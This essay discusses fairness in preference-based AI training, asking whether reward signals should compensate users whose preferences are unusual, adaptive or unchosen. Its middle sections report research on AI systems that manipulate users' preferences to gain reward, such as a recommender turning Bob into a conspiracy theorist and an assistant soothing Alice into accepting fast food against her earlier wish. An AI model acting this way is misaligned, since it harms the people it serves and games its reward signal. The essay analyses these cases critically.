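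The residents who adapted to hardship are harder to help. If the chatbot answers gently about a refused benefit, it may leave out much of how to appeal, because appealing is stressful. These residents would like that answer more, but they might lose money they were entitled to. Their history gives them a claim to better treatment, but satisfying the preference that hardship produced could be a poor way to meet that claim. The council would do better to have the chatbot explain the appeal kindly.

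A council that looked for low scores would also miss many people who have adapted to hardship, because they are easy to please, like the villagers Nussbaum met.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that satisfying the preferences people would have if they were better informed avoids these problems for some changes of preference but not for others. If someone stops wanting a medicine because she learns that it is useless, her new preference is better informed. But when people adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, their new preferences are not better informed in any sense.

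### Preferences that the system itself produced

If an earlier chatbot taught residents to need reassurance, the people deciding how much that need should count may have helped create it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when developers train a system as if preferences were fixed, even though the system can change them.

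In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Suppose the system's reward at each step is Bob's rating at that moment. The first conspiracy theory scores −100 and each later one scores 100. After three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is more than the 0 the system would score by showing him nothing. Training will therefore favour turning Bob into someone he didn't want to become. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks have roughly this objective.

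Developers could instead score everything by Bob's preferences at the start. That protects him if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he already believes them when training begins, the system will keep showing them to him and will get no reward for helping him change his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and find that each either risks bad influence or is so cautious that the system should often do nothing.

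Endorsement doesn't settle which preferences a reward signal should count. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but once he was a poet he would be averse to the life. In another example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse her any unhealthy food. The assistant has been trained to maximise her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health instead. She ends up happy with fast food and with what the assistant did, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

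Compensation could make this problem worse, because a council that must raise the lowest score can do so by changing people's preferences instead of the answers. If the chatbot slowly got the minority to like blunt answers, their score could rise from 2 to 10 without lowering the majority's, and they might sincerely endorse their new preference. They would then resemble Beth, whose dean had her brainwashed into loving her work. So a developer who uses endorsement to decide who has a claim must at least check whether the system produced the endorsement.

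In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) want developers to govern how AI systems influence people's preferences over time. They would require the resulting values to be endorsed on reflection, well grounded in evidence, and protected from manipulation. This is a better test than endorsement alone, though it needs an account of manipulation, which philosophers have found hard to give.

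Kanwal and Tran also review evidence that blurs the distinction between choosing a preference and merely having it. After people choose between two options, they often come to value the chosen one more, especially if they had no firm preference beforehand. A rater who picks the gentle answer almost at random may like gentle answers a little better afterwards, even though she didn't choose to develop that taste.

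### What averaging and favouring the worst-off assume

Most developers don't deliberately apply any of these theories, but their methods still affect how well a model serves people who are hard to satisfy. Suppose a developer can buy 1,000 human comparisons to improve a personalised chatbot for two equally large groups. Every 100 comparisons used for the first group raise each member's welfare by 1 unit. The second group has unusual tastes, so the same improvement takes 300 comparisons.

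| Rule | Comparisons for first group | Comparisons for second group | First group's gain | Second group's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average welfare | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Equal shares | 500 | 500 | 5 | 1.67 |
| Highest welfare for the worst-off | 250 | 750 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Under averaging, being hard to satisfy gives the second group no claim. In this example the group gets no comparisons, because the developer can always do more good by using the next one on someone else. If the benefits shrank as the first group got more comparisons, the second group would receive some, but only once a comparison used on them would raise the total more.

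Averaging is not Dworkin's view, though both deny extra help to people with expensive tastes. Dworkin would give the second group an equal share and no more, whereas averaging can give them less. Dividing the comparisons equally is much closer to his auction. The second group still does worse under that division, and Cohen would ask whether its members could have avoided their expensive tastes.

Favouring the worst-off group has the opposite effect. In the MaxMin-RLHF method that Chakraborty and colleagues propose, the developer looks for the model π that achieves

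max over π of minᵤ *F*ᵤ(π),

where *F*ᵤ(π) is the expected reward of group *u*, less a penalty for drifting from the original model. Nothing in the formula represents why a group's reward is low. Residents who deliberately trained themselves to dislike blunt answers get the same priority as residents whose employers frightened them.

MaxMin-RLHF groups people by what they prefer, so residents with any of the five histories would end up in the same group. In effect, it treats every preference as a circumstance. To follow Roemer, a developer would instead record some of the raters' circumstances and compare, for instance, the hardest-to-please tenth of people from one background with the hardest-to-please tenth from another.

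Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, describe an objection to rules that help people because they have little. Such rules would require others to keep resupplying someone who squanders what he gets. The paper suggests limiting further help to people who aren't responsible for having too little. The same objection applies to a guaranteed minimum and to extra weight for low scores. A modest extra weight may also achieve nothing, since the majority's gains still decide the outcome if each member of the minority counts five times.

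But it is sometimes reasonable to ignore how a preference arose. If a resident can't follow blunt instructions about her medicine, she needs instructions she can follow, even if her own choices made her this particular. The strength of her claim depends on how much harm she would otherwise suffer. Her claim would be much weaker if the chatbot were only recommending films, and in that case it seems fairer to ask her to accept an equal share.

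### Luck egalitarianism in machine-learning fairness

Machine-learning researchers had already used luck egalitarianism for a different purpose. In *Fairness in Machine Learning*, Binns (2017) discussed COMPAS, a system for predicting whether American offenders would reoffend. Its inputs included whether a person's family, friends or neighbourhood had high rates of crime, but not race. Nobody chooses their family, and many people have little choice of neighbourhood, so luck egalitarians would consider inequalities that arise from such facts unjust.

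Binns added that people sometimes deserve protection even from the effects of their choices. For example, someone might stay in a high-crime neighbourhood because she wants to improve it. Anderson had made a similar objection to luck egalitarianism on behalf of people who give up paid work to care for relatives.

Heidari and colleagues applied Roemer's rule to predictions and give an example about jobs. Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. If education counts as effort and gender as a circumstance, Alice ranks first among the women and Ben first among the men. Roemer's rule would give Alice and Ben the same job prospects, and might give Bob a worse job than Alice despite their equal education.

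Heidari and colleagues leave it to experts and the people affected to decide what counts as effort and what counts as a circumstance. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it doesn't help with the dispute about tastes.

All this work concerned who should get things that almost everyone wants, such as a job, a loan or a shorter sentence. A reward signal, however, has to combine the wishes of people who want different things. Binns noticed part of this difference when he pointed out that most work on fairness assumed everybody valued a given outcome equally, and that this assumption might fail for systems that personalise or recommend.

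### Finding out where a preference came from

Comparisons between outputs don't record whether people chose their preferences or endorse them. Binns saw a similar problem in decisions about people, because the available data usually lack the facts about someone's life needed to judge their responsibility.

Developers could find out whether a resident endorses her preference for gentle answers by asking if she would like to lose it. Finding out whether she chose it would be harder, because they would need to know how it began, what alternatives she had and what she knew about its downsides. Dworkin's view is therefore easier to apply than Cohen's, though this doesn't make it more likely to be true.

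Even a complete biography might not show clearly whether someone chose a preference. Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, imagine a child born into a circus family who has a talent for acrobatics and practises hard. Her family notices and trains her more, so she practises harder still. They think we can't divide her skill into a part due to luck and a part due to effort. Many tastes develop in the same way. A resident may have learned gentle manners from her parents and then spent years choosing friends and books that strengthened them.

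Answers also depend on how developers word the question. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people judge a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the odds are the same. A resident might likewise say she would keep her "appreciation of courtesy" but lose her "sensitivity to criticism", even if both phrases describe the same trait.

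Questions like these are intrusive, and developers could humiliate people by asking them, just as officials could. A council could reduce the problem by surveying a small anonymous sample, as Roemer suggested for patients. If most people who wanted gentle answers regretted wanting them, the council could offer the whole group some help. But this would treat individuals by what is typical of their group, so a few who had cultivated the preference would benefit, and people with an unusual history might get nothing.

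The least intrusive approach is to give every user the same budget and let her decide how to spend it, for example on human feedback about topics she cares about or on longer answers. Nobody would have to ask where her preferences came from. This approach fits Dworkin's view much better than Cohen's.

### When low satisfaction pays

If developers give extra weight to dissatisfied people, people have a reason to appear dissatisfied. The council's residents could do this even if they never report a number. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone who picks gentle answers 90 per cent of the time seems to prefer them by about 2.2 points. If she deliberately picks them 99 per cent of the time, she seems to prefer them by about 4.6 points.

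The majority can exaggerate as well. A council that favours the worst-off group chooses the gentle style, because the lowest score is then 4 instead of 2. If the majority can make its welfare under gentle answers look like 1, the council will switch to the blunt style. The minority could respond by making its welfare under blunt answers look like 0, and the council would switch back, so the outcome would depend on which group exaggerated more.

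Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study this problem mathematically in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a result she likes better by misreporting her preferences, whatever the other raters do. They show that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor a method that maximises average welfare is strategyproof. With the averaging method, a single dishonest rater can reduce average welfare almost to zero in the worst case.

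Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, a fully strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/*k* of the best possible average welfare, where *k* is the number of raters, or 2 per cent with 50 raters. This is because a theorem about voting implies that the method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options. The result is a worst case in a simplified model, so it can't be used to estimate how often real raters lie or how much harm their lies do.

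Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a partial solution that uses medians. Suppose five raters value gentleness at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The mean and the median are both 3. If the last rater claims to value it at 500, the mean rises to 102 but the median stays at 3. Under some extra assumptions, raters gain little by misreporting to their method, and it gets close to the best average welfare when there are many raters and a lot of data.

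A median can also remove the influence of an honest minority. If eight raters value gentleness at 0 and two value it at 10, the mean is 2 and the median is 0. These figures would be the same whether the two raters were lying or had a strong, sincere need. A developer who wants to compensate people for unusual preferences therefore has to accept some risk of exaggeration or find a way to check who is sincere.

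*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) designs payment mechanisms meant to make truthful reports worthwhile even for strategic raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues think that payment schemes are often impractical.

Basing compensation on a preference's history would change what people have a reason to lie about. On Dworkin's view, residents would gain by saying they regret their preference, and on Cohen's 1989 view by saying they never chose it. Regret is easier to check. The council could offer people who say they regret the preference a course to help them get used to blunt answers. Those who sincerely regret it have a reason to accept, and most people who are pleased with it would probably refuse. It is hard to think of a similar test for whether someone chose her preference years ago.

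A single user among millions has little reason to misreport. Misreporting is a more serious worry when a few hundred paid raters shape a model, or when an organised group wants to influence it.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Some critics think developers shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should agree on these standards. They treat the preferences developers collect only as information about what matters.

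They also point out that raters often aren't reporting their own wants. A developer may ask which answer is more helpful or more truthful, and a rater can answer regardless of which one she would enjoy. If the council's raters were judging which style most residents would understand, a rater outvoted on that question of fact would have no more claim to compensation than an outvoted juror. The dispute between Dworkin and Cohen matters for thumbs-up ratings and personalised systems, where people do say what they want for themselves.

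Giving everyone's preferences equal weight can be wrong even when people report them honestly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that most users would enjoy a model that wrote copyrighted stories. Developers might still give copyright holders a veto, because the model could be unfair to the writers even if users enjoy it. When raters judge whether an output is harmful, developers might also choose more raters from among the people it could harm, who often know more about its effects. Both proposals give some people more influence because of their rights or knowledge, not because of how they came by their preferences.

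Two papers go further in limiting what preferences can justify. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that a system trained to win raters' approval is aligned with that procedure but not necessarily with justice, since a discriminatory policy can be popular. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper, argues that developers should aim for competence within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and adapt to people's differing values only where those limits allow.

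Such limits narrow the problem. If some residents wanted the chatbot to lie to them about their illnesses, the council could refuse without asking whether they had chosen that preference. But blunt and gentle answers can both be accurate, honest and lawful, so the council would still have to decide between them. Neither limit determines how much the minority's disappointment should count.

### Whether principles for states bind developers

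Dworkin and Cohen were mainly concerned with what citizens owe one another and what governments may do. A private company could reply that it isn't a government. A café needn't hire a string quartet for a customer who can't enjoy lunch without one, even if he didn't choose that taste, and he can eat elsewhere.

This reply is persuasive when users have good alternatives and little at stake. It doesn't help the council, because the council is part of the state and its residents may have nowhere else to get advice about their benefits. The reply is also weaker if a few companies provide the systems that almost everyone needs for work, school or medical care.

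Companies may have commercial reasons to resist compensation. Arif Khan and colleagues make a similar point about employers and banks. An employer needs workers who are qualified now, not workers who would have been qualified in better circumstances, and a bank needs customers who will repay. A developer who made a chatbot slower and gentler to help a fifth of its users might lose some of the others to a competitor. The developer may still owe the minority something, but this risk suggests that a voluntary promise to help them would be fragile.

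Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, thinks the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) suggests that a fair process of public deliberation should produce the principles that settle what each party can claim from an AI assistant. Such a process would give the council's decision more authority than a developer's private opinion has. But it might not favour people with unchosen preferences. In the Chilean survey about smoking, most respondents held adults responsible for smoking whatever their parents did.

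The residents whose preference came from an earlier chatbot have a claim that doesn't depend on the arguments above. People who cause harm normally have to help repair it, whether or not they govern anyone. If a developer's product taught residents to need constant reassurance, and the developer could have foreseen this, it should pay for gentle answers or for help in doing without them. It would be unfair to make the other residents pay, because they had no part in creating the need.
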